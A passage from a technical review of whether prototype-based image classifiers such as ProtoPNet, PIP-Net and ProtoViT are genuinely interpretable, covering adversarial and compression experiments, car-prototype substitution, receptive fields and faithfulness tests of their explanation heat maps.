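| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training makes the matches much harder to move, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A match can still be moved in more than a quarter of the photographs.

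The percentages in the last column are somewhat less dramatic than they look. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted the photograph as a success if any one attempt worked. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would produce the 93.0%. An attempt worked if the prototype scored higher at an arbitrary new patch than at its old location. Nobody checked whether each new match looked absurd. The figures therefore show that the location of a match is easy to change, but the claim that the new matches are senseless rests on the printed examples.

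*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) had already reported something similar in ProtoPNet's forerunner, the network by Li and colleagues that uses a decoder to draw its prototypes. This network had 15 prototypes of handwritten digits. One image of a 2 was 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. After Zheng and colleagues added noise, the image was 1.29 from that prototype and its nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still labelled the image a 2, so a user would have read that it was a 2 because it looked like a 0. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about ten times what Hoffmann and colleagues allowed.

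The diagnosis in this earlier paper also fits ProtoPNet. A theory of self-explaining models had required the weights a model puts on its concepts to stay stable when the input changes slightly. The forerunner meets this requirement because its weights are constants. However, the requirement does not cover the model's first stage, which turns the image into distances, and Zheng and colleagues trace the failure to that stage.

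### Compressed photographs

The second experiment tests the other half of the equivalence, that patches that look alike to people always get similar scores. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, leaving faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality, and trained three new ProtoPNets. This setup was meant to represent a dataset whose images come from different sources, as medical images often do.

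They then showed the networks test photographs of the compressed species, both with and without compression. With compression, the best-matching prototypes and patches resembled each other in ways that people would expect. Without it, the scores of those prototypes fell sharply, though the photographs looked almost the same. The order of the prototypes changed too, so a user couldn't correct for the difference by scaling all the scores up.

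| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs fell by more than the table shows. Photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the entire loss comes from the species whose training photographs were compressed. If each species has about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species dropped by 63 to 72 percentage points, and the networks recognised at most 28% to 37% of their test photographs once the compression was removed.

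The likely reason is that a network that detects compression can rule out half of the species before using any features of the bird. This shortcut seems to have raised accuracy, since networks with the same backbones reached only 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% with ordinary photographs in the first experiment. Yet a user who inspected the explanations for compressed photographs would have seen heads matched with heads. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the explanations don't meaningfully show how important the compression is, and the prototype pictures could hardly show this, since people can barely see the compression.

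Compressing some of the training photographs at random reduces the problem with little loss of accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, the networks classified 76.3% to 77.7% of the original test photographs correctly and 74.6% to 76.6% of the partly compressed set. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by about two points for ResNet-34 and hardly at all for the other two backbones. The scores of the leading prototypes also became much steadier, although the problem did not disappear. But someone has to suspect compression before applying this remedy, and an explanation that shows no sign of the problem gives no one a reason to look for it. Hoffmann and colleagues think other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, could have the same effect, but they did not test this.

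### Fragility and ordinary photographs

One may object that the experiments show these networks to be fragile, not uninterpretable. Faint noise can mislead image classifiers of all kinds. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed such noise at the predicted species instead of the explanation, the accuracy of both standard ProtoPNets fell to 0.0%. No one infers from this that ProtoPNet can't recognise birds in normal photographs, so perhaps no one should infer that its matches are meaningless there either. Hoffmann and colleagues find the noise result "not overly surprising", write that ProtoPNets usually reach decisions people can understand, and present their paper as a call for caution. These statements are milder than their argument, which makes the equivalence of network and human similarity a necessary condition for interpretability.

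In the noise test, noise that people can't see changes the similarity score, so the score must depend partly on something other than the features people can see. The test doesn't measure how much this matters when nobody has tampered with the photograph, because the noise was computed specifically to exploit that dependence.

The compression test is better evidence on that point. Nobody designed the traces of compression to mislead the network, and datasets from mixed sources are common, though it is uncommon for compression to coincide perfectly with half of the classes. Elhadri and colleagues also reprint an example that involves no manipulation. In it, ProtoTree, the version with a decision tree, gives parts of a test photograph scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for prototypes that people may not find similar to them. We can't tell how often this happens from one photograph chosen to illustrate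 the problem, but Elhadri and colleagues consider the gap between the network's similarity and human similarity unresolved in current prototype methods.

The fragility also has a cause that shallow networks lack. In a model such as LVQ, which measures the distance between an image $x$ and a prototype $p$ pixel by pixel, noise $\delta$ can change the distance by no more than the length of the noise itself:

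$$|\,d(x+\delta,\,p) - d(x,\,p)\,| \le \|\delta\|$$

For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, if noise changes no pixel by more than 8/255, no distance can change by more than about 0.88. With Zheng and colleagues' allowance of 0.3, the limit would be 8.4, a much weaker guarantee. The same inequality holds for ProtoPNet's distances, but there $\delta$ is the change in the latent vector. The backbone can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in that vector, and ordinary training puts no useful limit on how large. Zheng and colleagues suggest imposing such a limit. The fragility and the complaint about interpretability therefore both come from the backbone.

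Another objection is that requiring an exact equivalence is too strict, and this seems right. Two experienced birdwatchers would sometimes disagree about whether two wings look alike, but they can still explain their identifications to each other. A more reasonable requirement is that, on the photographs a network will actually receive, high scores nearly always go to patches that its users would call similar, and patches that look the same get similar scores. A network can meet this requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and measuring that takes human judges. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* reports one such comparison, in which people judged 1,156 pairs of prototypes and patches. The compression experiment is a problem even under this weaker requirement, because two almost identical photographs received very different scores.

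A defender could also say that ProtoPNet makes some of its faults visible. If a prototype shows a twig, for example, anyone can see that it isn't part of the bird. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), which proposes a faster way to correct such models, claims that users can easily identify problems in a trained ProtoPNet. That is plausible for faults like the twig, but not for the networks that relied on compression, because their prototypes looked right.

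### Car prototypes in a bird classifier

If a prototype's picture explains what the network responds to, a bird classifier should work badly when its prototypes come from photographs of cars. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tried this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a prototype network whose backbone is a vision transformer. This newer kind of image network divides a picture into small squares and relates them to one another. ProtoViT compares vectors by angle instead of distance. A prototype can cover up to four squares, so its similarity scores go up to 4.

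Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT has a projection step that ties each prototype to a real photograph. Baniecki and Biecek trained the network normally on birds. Then, for each prototype, they searched car photographs for the part with the most similar latent representation and replaced the prototype with it. Finally, they retuned the classification head. They did the same with 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species that are not in the training data. For comparison, they trained networks that used car photographs in the normal projection step. That step only accepts patches from the prototype's own class, so they assigned the cars to bird species at random.

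| Backbone | Normal bird prototypes | Closest parts of unfamiliar birds | Closest parts of cars | Cars assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

With the CaiT backbone, replacing bird parts with the closest car parts lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The car parts worked as well as parts from unfamiliar birds, although another species' wing is more relevant to identifying a bird than a car door is. With the smallest backbone, DeiT-Tiny, using car parts lowered accuracy by 6.7 points.

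Baniecki and Biecek picked each substitute because it was close to the original prototype in latent space. The network uses only a prototype's vector, not its picture, and similar vectors produce similar scores. Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection relies on the same idea. Retuning the head can then make up for some of the remaining difference. The comparison with randomly assigned cars suggests that closeness did much to preserve accuracy, because accuracy was 6.5 to 11.2 points lower with those cars even though the usual training procedure tunes the head after projection in that case too. Even those networks classified at least 68.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species, so good accuracy evidently depends very little on what the prototypes' pictures show.

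The experiment shows that a network's accuracy in classifying birds is no evidence that its prototype pictures explain how it does so, because a prototype could have a very different picture and work nearly as well. It does not show that the normal network recognises birds by their likeness to cars, or that its original prototypes were misleading. Baniecki and Biecek go further and take their results as a sign that the networks are inherently uninterpretable.

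The matched pairs are more direct evidence of a semantic gap, since they involve unaltered photographs. One prototype pairs a bird's belly with a headlight, and another pairs black wings with black car doors. In the explanation for a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match is between the bird's eye and a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. People might still see a resemblance in these pairs. An eye and a headlight are both round and shiny, and a user who saw blue feathers matched with blue paint might reasonably conclude that the prototype stands for blue. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such a reading is only a biased guess, because people tend to find the similarity they have been told to expect. Two patches nearly always have several things in common, and the user can't tell from the score which of them counted.

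Baniecki and Biecek also report that someone who controls training can make a prototype network change its answer in response to a hidden trigger while the displayed explanation conceals the cause.

### PIP-Net and the sun or the dog

Several later designs try to bring the network's similarity closer to a person's. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) describes a mammogram network, built by Barnett, Chen, Rudin and others, some of whom also created ProtoPNet, that steers prototypes towards regions experts have marked as relevant. The marks bring human judgement into training, but they show only where to look, not which features of a region should count as similar.

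*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, attributes the semantic gap mainly to how earlier networks use class labels. In its example, a network has to sort cartoon pictures of two children into happy and sad. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But ProtoPNet and ProtoTree train all pictures of a class to be near the same prototypes, so a network could place suns and dogs together in latent space and use a single prototype for both. It would classify perfectly, but its explanation would imply that a sun "looks like" a dog. This is especially likely if the network has few prototypes. ProtoPNet has ten per class, enough to represent suns and dogs separately, but its training doesn't require it to do so.

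PIP-Net therefore starts by learning prototypes without any class labels. The training procedure makes two altered versions of each photograph, using changes that would still leave the two looking similar to a person. For each position in the photograph, the backbone produces a list of values, one per prototype, which add up to 1 and can be read as the probability that the patch belongs to each prototype. Training then pushes the two versions of a patch towards the same prototype by minimising

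$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid of patches, and $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the lists for the two versions of the patch at position $(h,w)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number that is high when the lists agree. With two prototypes, for example, a patch with values 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions gives 0.82 and contributes about 0.20 to the sum. If the second version has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the result is 0.18 and the contribution rises to about 1.71. The loss reaches zero only when both versions belong entirely to the same prototype.

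A network could satisfy the first loss term by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. Nauta and colleagues prevent this with a second loss term, which rewards the network for using each prototype at least once in every small batch of training photographs. After ten rounds of training with both terms, they add the class labels and train the whole network for another 60 rounds, still using both terms.

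Human judgement enters this procedure through the choice of alterations. This mainly helps with one half of Hoffmann and colleagues' equivalence, because the network learns to treat patches alike when they differ only in ways that people consider unimportant. If the alterations include compression, for instance, the network should learn to ignore it. The procedure does less for the other half, because neither term directly prevents two things that look different from sharing a prototype. Leaving out class labels only makes the network less likely to combine suns with dogs.

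Nauta and colleagues test the result by measuring the purity of prototypes on the bird photographs. For each prototype, they take the ten test patches with the highest scores and check how often they contain the same body part, using the part positions marked by Wah and colleagues' workers. Average purity is 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.65 for PIP-Net with a ResNet backbone, and 0.93 for PIP-Net with the more recent ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net closes the semantic gap.

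Some of the improvement comes from the backbone. ProtoPNet's figure of 0.46 is for a ResNet, so it is fairer to compare it with PIP-Net's 0.65 with ResNet. The purity figures also give some reason to doubt that class labels are mainly to blame. After the first stage of training, which uses no labels, PIP-Net's purity was only 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt, and it rose when Nauta and colleagues added the labels. Labels can evidently help each prototype correspond to a single part, at least when the network has already learned to treat altered versions of a patch alike.

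Purity also doesn't quite measure whether the network's similarity is human similarity. A prototype could match heads every time because of a texture no user would notice. Conversely, Nauta and colleagues observe that a prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly on purity even though everyone could understand it.

PIP-Net is also meant to detect photographs that show nothing it has learned. No prototype should be present in such a photograph, so every class should score close to zero. In Nauta and colleagues' own test, a network trained on cats and dogs classified only 12.9% of bird photographs as familiar. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce such results with networks trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, which classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar on average and never abstained. The two tests used different data, so they do not directly contradict each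 other, but birds ought to be easy to tell apart from X-rays. The car substitution does not work on PIP-Net, because it has no projection step to exploit.

### Separating colour from shape

Even when two patches clearly show the same part, a user may not know whether colour, shape or texture makes them similar. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) note that neural networks tend to favour texture and colour while people tend to favour shape, so a user's first guess may well be wrong. *This Looks Like Those*, by Ma, Zhao, Chen and Rudin, shows several patches for each prototype instead of one. Pach and colleagues reply that more patches don't reveal which feature matters, because every patch has all three.

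Their network, LucidPPN, limits what each part of the model can respond to. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a very small colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes. Each branch scores how strongly a given prototype is present at each position, from 0 to 1, and the network multiplies the two scores. If a head matches a prototype at 0.9 in shape and texture but only 0.2 in colour, the combined score is 0.18, and the user can see that colour lowered it. LucidPPN also uses a separate network to divide the bird into parts, so that the first prototype of every species might be the head and the second the belly.

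Pach and colleagues tested the effect of colour by changing the hues of bird photographs while keeping their brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%, while LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3%. A birdwatcher would also struggle to identify a green cardinal, so PIP-Net's large drop isn't a mistake in itself. But a user looking at PIP-Net's patches could not have told how heavily it relied on colour. A user can measure this with LucidPPN. Colour adds only 1.6 points to the greyscale branch's accuracy, but because the network multiplies the colour and greyscale scores, wrong colours lower its accuracy by about ten points.

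Pach and colleagues also showed 60 online workers, 30 for each network, the prototypes but not the scores, and asked them to predict which of two species the network had chosen. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net and 50% for guessing. The difference between the networks is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

Of the repairs discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting Hoffmann and colleagues' original demand for shared reasons. The colour branch has no access to shape, so no one has to check whether it relies on shape. But that guarantee doesn't extend to the greyscale branch, which is an ordinary deep network. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate shape from texture, the distinction on which they expect networks and people to differ.

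### Fixed directions in latent space

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the latent space itself by fixing the prototypes before training begins. ProtoPNet's prototypes move during training while the backbone is also changing, so it needs extra loss terms and a projection step. In OPAL, each class gets five dimensions of its own, which makes 1,000 dimensions for 200 bird species. Each prototype is a vector with a 1 in one of those dimensions and 0 everywhere else, so the prototypes are all at right angles to one another. Training adjusts only the network that maps photographs into this space.

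At every position in the photograph, the scores of the 1,000 prototypes add up to 1. If one prototype scores 0.9, the others total only 0.1, so no position can strongly support two prototypes. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score and the position where it occurred. It then scales the vector of 1,000 highest scores to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each species, which gives equal weight to that species' five prototypes and none to the rest. The network predicts the species with the nearest target.

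OPAL with a small ConvNeXt backbone classifies 85.6% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same backbone without prototypes. It beats that backbone on all five datasets in the comparison, by an average of 1.56 points. This is useful to anyone worried that prototypes reduce accuracy, but it has no bearing on whether the prototypes mean anything to people.

Carretero and colleagues rely mostly on examples to show that the network's similarity is human similarity. One prototype matches the ears of different Abyssinian cats, and another matches the eyes of different Maltese dogs. They also report the second-best results among prototype methods for consistency and stability on the bird photographs.

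Prototypes at right angles to one another differ in latent space, but people may not be able to see the difference. The third dimension reserved for a species gets its meaning from training, which is guided only by the species labels. OPAL has no counterpart to PIP-Net's loss term, which rewards agreement between patches that people would find alike. The backbone therefore still determines which features of an ear activate the prototype. A user who sees the same ear highlighted in ten photographs knows which region activated the prototype, but not whether the activation came from the ear's outline, its fur or the contrast with the background.

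## Whether the highlighted patch is the part that was compared

Asking whether an eye resembles a headlight only makes sense if the network compared those regions. ProtoPNet presents the regions in its explanations as the ones it compared. When a user sees a box around the woodpecker's head next to a box from a training photograph, they will conclude that the network matched the two regions. If either box is in the wrong place, the explanation is wrong, even if the network's similarity scores match the user's judgments perfectly.

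### From 49 scores to a box

The photograph has 50,176 pixels, so each of a prototype's 49 similarity scores corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Chen and colleagues' program stretches the grid of scores to the size of the photograph by bicubic interpolation, which fills in the values between the 49 points along smooth curves. The top 5% of these values, about 2,500 pixels, determine the box. ProtoTree sets every score except the highest to zero before stretching the grid.

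This procedure relies on an assumption, stated in Elhadri and colleagues' survey, that each grid position maps back to a region of the photograph. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues object that this mapping ignores how the backbone is built. Any two backbones that produce the same 49 scores get the same box, even if their scores depend on different pixels. The smooth heat map also leads non-experts to believe that the importance of every pixel was estimated. And if two distant grid positions have nearly equal scores, the rectangle around both may mostly cover the area between them.

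### What a latent patch depends on

The receptive field of a value inside a network is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a typical convolutional layer, each output depends on a 3 by 3 block of values from the layer before. After one such layer, an output depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and after two, on 5 by 5. Pooling layers make the field grow faster by keeping only the highest value in each 2 by 2 block. Neighbouring positions then lie two pixels apart, so the next 3 by 3 layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two.

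Suppose layer $l$ combines blocks of width $k_l$ and moves $s_l$ positions from one block to the next. The width $r_l$ of the receptive field and the spacing $j_l$ between neighbouring positions, both in pixels, are then

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\,j_{l-1}$$

Both start at 1. For VGG-19, a common backbone for ProtoPNet, the rule gives these widths:

| Layers | Grid afterwards | Spacing | Width of receptive field |
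|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions and pooling | 112 by 112 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions and pooling | 56 by 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 convolutions and pooling | 28 by 28 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 convolutions and pooling | 14 by 14 | 16 | 124 |
| 4 convolutions and pooling | 7 by 7 | 32 | 268 |

The two layers that ProtoPNet adds use blocks of width 1, so they don't change the size of the window of pixels that each latent patch can depend on. The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so the latent patch in the middle of the grid can depend on all of it. The window of a corner patch runs past the edges of the photograph and covers about 45% of it. The average coverage over all 49 positions is 70.4%.

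Carmichael and colleagues report the same average for VGG-19 and 52.5% for VGG-16, which has three fewer layers. The average is 100% for most of the backbones in earlier prototype networks. They conclude that these networks localise to the entire image rather than parts of it.

That conclusion is about which pixels can affect a score, not how much each one does. A pixel at the far edge of the receptive field may have almost no influence, so a box could be roughly right even when the receptive field covers the whole image.

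### A correct comparison with a false picture

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves that enlarging the grid can fail completely. Its example uses a network with two convolutional layers and a 3 by 3 pixel image that is all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. Both layers use a 3 by 3 block of weights with a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else, so each output copies the value diagonally above and to the left of its position. The first layer moves the 1 from the top left corner to the centre. The second layer keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 in the bottom right corner. Enlarging this grid would highlight the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that mattered is at the top left.

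The network in this example has made no mistake. If it compared the 1 with a prototype, the score would be correct, and a classification head could use it as the designers claim. Only the picture of the comparison would be wrong. The same could be true of the woodpecker. Its head prototype contributes 7.669 points, but we can't tell from the box whether those points came from the bird's head.

Wolf and colleagues make this distinction with a list of axioms that a faithful explanation must satisfy. They find that the decision is faithful to the distances between latent patches and prototypes if one removes the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score, because the class totals are then plain weighted sums of distances. The pictures violate three axioms because they can highlight pixels that don't affect the score, their values don't add up to the distance they are supposed to explain, and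 the cut-off at the top 5% hides pixels that do affect the score.

Highlighting irrelevant pixels is the most serious of these faults, since few users would try to add up a heat map. The example is contrived, because no one would expect training to produce a backbone that moves everything to the opposite corner, but it proves that enlargement does not guarantee that the highlighted patch is the part that was compared. Experiments are needed to show how far the pictures are wrong in trained networks.

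### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

If a picture highlights the pixels that produced a similarity score, blacking them out should lower the score. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace a score back through the backbone. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the pixels layer by layer, and SmoothGrads estimates how strongly small changes to each pixel would affect the score. They used randomly chosen pixels as a baseline.

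For each method, they blacked out up to 2% of the photograph, starting with the pixels the method ranked highest, and recalculated the score at the same grid position. The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained for matches in test photographs, so lower values are better.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
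| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's own pictures are hardly better than random pixels. ProtoPNet's pictures of cropped birds are much better and come fairly close to the alternatives. Xu-Darme and colleagues think this is probably because a cropped bird fills most of the photograph and is hard to miss.

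A highlighted patch was counted as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. In ProtoTree's own pictures, 35.4% of prototypes and 51.9% of matches in test photographs were irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. A user of the original pictures could have concluded that the network was comparing tree branches and rejected it for a fault it didn't have. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, 16.6% of matches were irrelevant even with PRP, so some of its apparent reliance on the background may be real.

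These experiments also qualify the claim that prototypes localise to the entire image. When Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out pixels in the order given by PRP, the average score of ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50 fell below 20% of its original value before 2% of the photograph was blacked out. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop took about 7%. A small group of pixels therefore seems to be necessary for a match, but it may not be sufficient, since the score could also depend on the surrounding pixels.

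### Changing everything else

The opposite test leaves the highlighted region alone and changes the rest of the photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, define the misalignment of a prototype $p$ on a photograph $x$ as

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \;\lVert \text{sim}(p, f(x)) - \text{sim}(p, f(\bar{x})) \rVert$$

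Here $f$ is the backbone, $\text{sim}$ gives the whole grid of similarity scores, and $\bar{x}$ can be any image that differs from $x$ only outside the highlighted region. If nothing outside the region affects the scores, $\Delta$ is zero.

Nobody can try every possible image, so Sacha and colleagues search for a damaging one with projected gradient descent, the method Hoffmann and colleagues used to move matches. For each bird photograph, they take the highest-scoring prototype and adjust the pixels outside its box to lower its score. Their box is larger than Chen and colleagues' because it encloses the top 10% of values.

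ProtoPNet's highest score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The pixels outside the box clearly matter. But this was a strong, deliberate attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it could change each of them by almost 13 times as much as Hoffmann and colleagues allowed. About three quarters of the score remained, so the box evidently contains much of what the score depends on. With VGG-16 as the backbone instead of ResNet-34, the score fell by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field.

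Prototype networks built on vision transformers depend far more on the rest of the image. In a transformer, every square can exchange information with every other square at each layer. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested trained networks by encoding each region shown in an explanation with all other squares removed. On the bird photographs, the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. The accuracy of ProtoViT, the network in the car experiment, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to guessing.

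The networks had not seen isolated regions in training, which could have lowered their accuracy, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the networks' last layers and head on such regions. Accuracy recovered only to 54.3% for ProtoPNet and 15.4% for ProtoViT. The researchers also tested whole photographs with one region at a time painted over in the mean colour. ProtoPNet still assigned the missing regions 83.7% of their original evidence on average, so the score for a bird's head could remain mostly intact after the head was painted over.

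### Drawing a better picture

Wolf and colleagues want to keep the network almost as it is and replace the picture. Their method, ProtoPFaith, gives each pixel a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. This value is the average change in the result when that pixel is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pixels, with a neutral value in place of those still missing. Suppose an image has two pixels and the result is 0 with neither, 1 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 6 with both. The first pixel adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The second pixel adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full result of 6, as they should. An exact calculation is impossible with tens of thousands of pixels, so ProtoPFaith approximates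 the values.

To test the method, Wolf and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's source photograph and measured how far the photograph's latent patches moved from the prototype. By this measure, ProtoPFaith's rankings had more than 1,000 times the effect of ProtoPNet's. Xu-Darme and colleagues found a much smaller gap, but they measured the share of a similarity score that remained, not the distance. Both tests favour the new pictures, but the factor of 1,000 doesn't measure how wrong the old boxes look.

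ProtoPFaith's pictures are harder to read because they spread over much of the photograph, often including the background, so one can no longer cut out a neat patch. Wolf and colleagues infer that the prototypes encode most of the image, and they acknowledge a trade-off between faithful pictures and understandable ones. On chest X-rays, ProtoPFaith's pictures seem more useful because they include parts of the lung, whereas ProtoPNet's mostly show background.

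This repair relies on post hoc methods (PRP, SmoothGrads and Shapley values), which ProtoPNet was built mainly to avoid. Evaluations of PRP have also given mixed results. Xu-Darme and colleagues found it the most faithful option in four of their five comparisons. Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order PRP gave. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the similarity score recovered only after they had restored every pixel.

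A better picture can correct the explanation if it shows that a score came from the bird's head, because the network then did match a part with a part and only the old box was wrong. But if the score came from most of the photograph, the network never made the comparison between parts that its designers describe, and a better picture can only reveal this. Xu-Darme and colleagues recommend better pictures but don't think they are enough even in the first case. Because patches that are close in latent space may not look alike, they conclude that these networks are "currently not inherently self-explainable".

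### Changing the network

Sacha and colleagues keep the architecture and change the training. They pass each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise any difference between the two grids of scores. They also cover random rectangles in half the training photographs with grey or noise. The table shows the effect of their attack on networks with the usual training and with the best version of the new training. The box shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers.

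| Network | Fall in score, usual training | Fall in score, new training | Shift of box, usual training | Shift of box, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |

ProtoPNet improves most and loses no accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the second pass makes training about 40% longer. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, barely improves. The receptive field is as large as before, so the new training weakens influence from outside the patch but does not rule it out.

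Carmichael and colleagues argue that both the highlighting and the architecture must change. Their network, PixPNet, calculates exactly which pixels each latent patch can depend on and spreads the patch's score over all of them. With a full backbone, this would often highlight the whole photograph, so they also shorten the backbone. When they use VGG-13 only up to its fourth pooling layer, each latent patch depends on a window of at most 76 by 76 pixels, which covers 9.7% of the photograph on average, and changes outside that window cannot affect the patch's score.

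The smaller window lowers accuracy somewhat. This version classifies 75.3% of uncropped bird photographs correctly, compared with 80.1% for a PixPNet with all of VGG-19's convolutional layers and an average window of 70.4%. The most accurate PixPNet in the comparison reaches 81.8%, but its windows cover the entire photograph, so it can't be said to compare parts. Even the smallest windows are about a third of the photograph's width, and the method doesn't show which pixels inside them mattered.

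For transformers, Tomczyk and colleagues also change the architecture. Their network divides the bird into six parts and encodes each one separately, so that no other part can influence its score. It also scores pairs of parts, which the explanation lists as separate items. With their largest backbone, the network classifies 91.9% of the bird photographs correctly, only 0.7 percentage points less than when the parts can exchange information freely. The contributions it reports for the parts also predict the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks they tested. Users can now trust the location, but each part still passes through 40 transformer layers, and they have no better idea which features made the part similar to a prototype.

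## Whether the final scoring step can be read

The classification head should be the easiest part of a prototype network to follow, because in ProtoPNet it only multiplies and adds. However, Saralajew and colleagues argue that most heads can mislead users about which prototypes decided the result. They propose a different head based on an older network, Classification-by-Components.

### Radial basis function networks

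The value of a radial basis function depends only on how far a point lies from a fixed centre. A radial basis function (RBF) network stores several centres, calculates one such function for each, and adds up the results with learned weights. In the standard version, the score of class $c$ for an input $x$ is

$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2(x,p_k)}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

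Here $p_k$ is a centre, $d$ is the straight-line distance, and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of that centre for the class. The constant $\sigma_k$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The exponential is 1 at the centre, about 0.37 at a squared distance of $\sigma_k$, and about 0.05 at a squared distance of $3\sigma_k$.

Like a radial basis function (RBF) head, ProtoPNet's head computes scores that fall with distance from stored points and adds them up with learned weights. It differs in using a logarithm instead of an exponential and in keeping only the best match among 49 latent patches. Saralajew and colleagues compared 13 earlier networks, starting with LeNet5 from 1998, and concluded that almost all of them have an RBF head with some added constraint or penalty.

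"Almost all" overstates it, since their table lists an RBF similarity for only eight of the 13 networks. One of those eight, ProtoTree, has a decision tree where the others have a sum. TesNet, PIP-Net, LucidPPN and ProtoViT use dot products or angles. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so a score that rises with the cosine also falls with distance. But PIP-Net doesn't fix the length of its vectors, so it is not strictly an RBF network. These exceptions matter little for the criticism that follows, which is about the weights.

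### When the closest prototype loses

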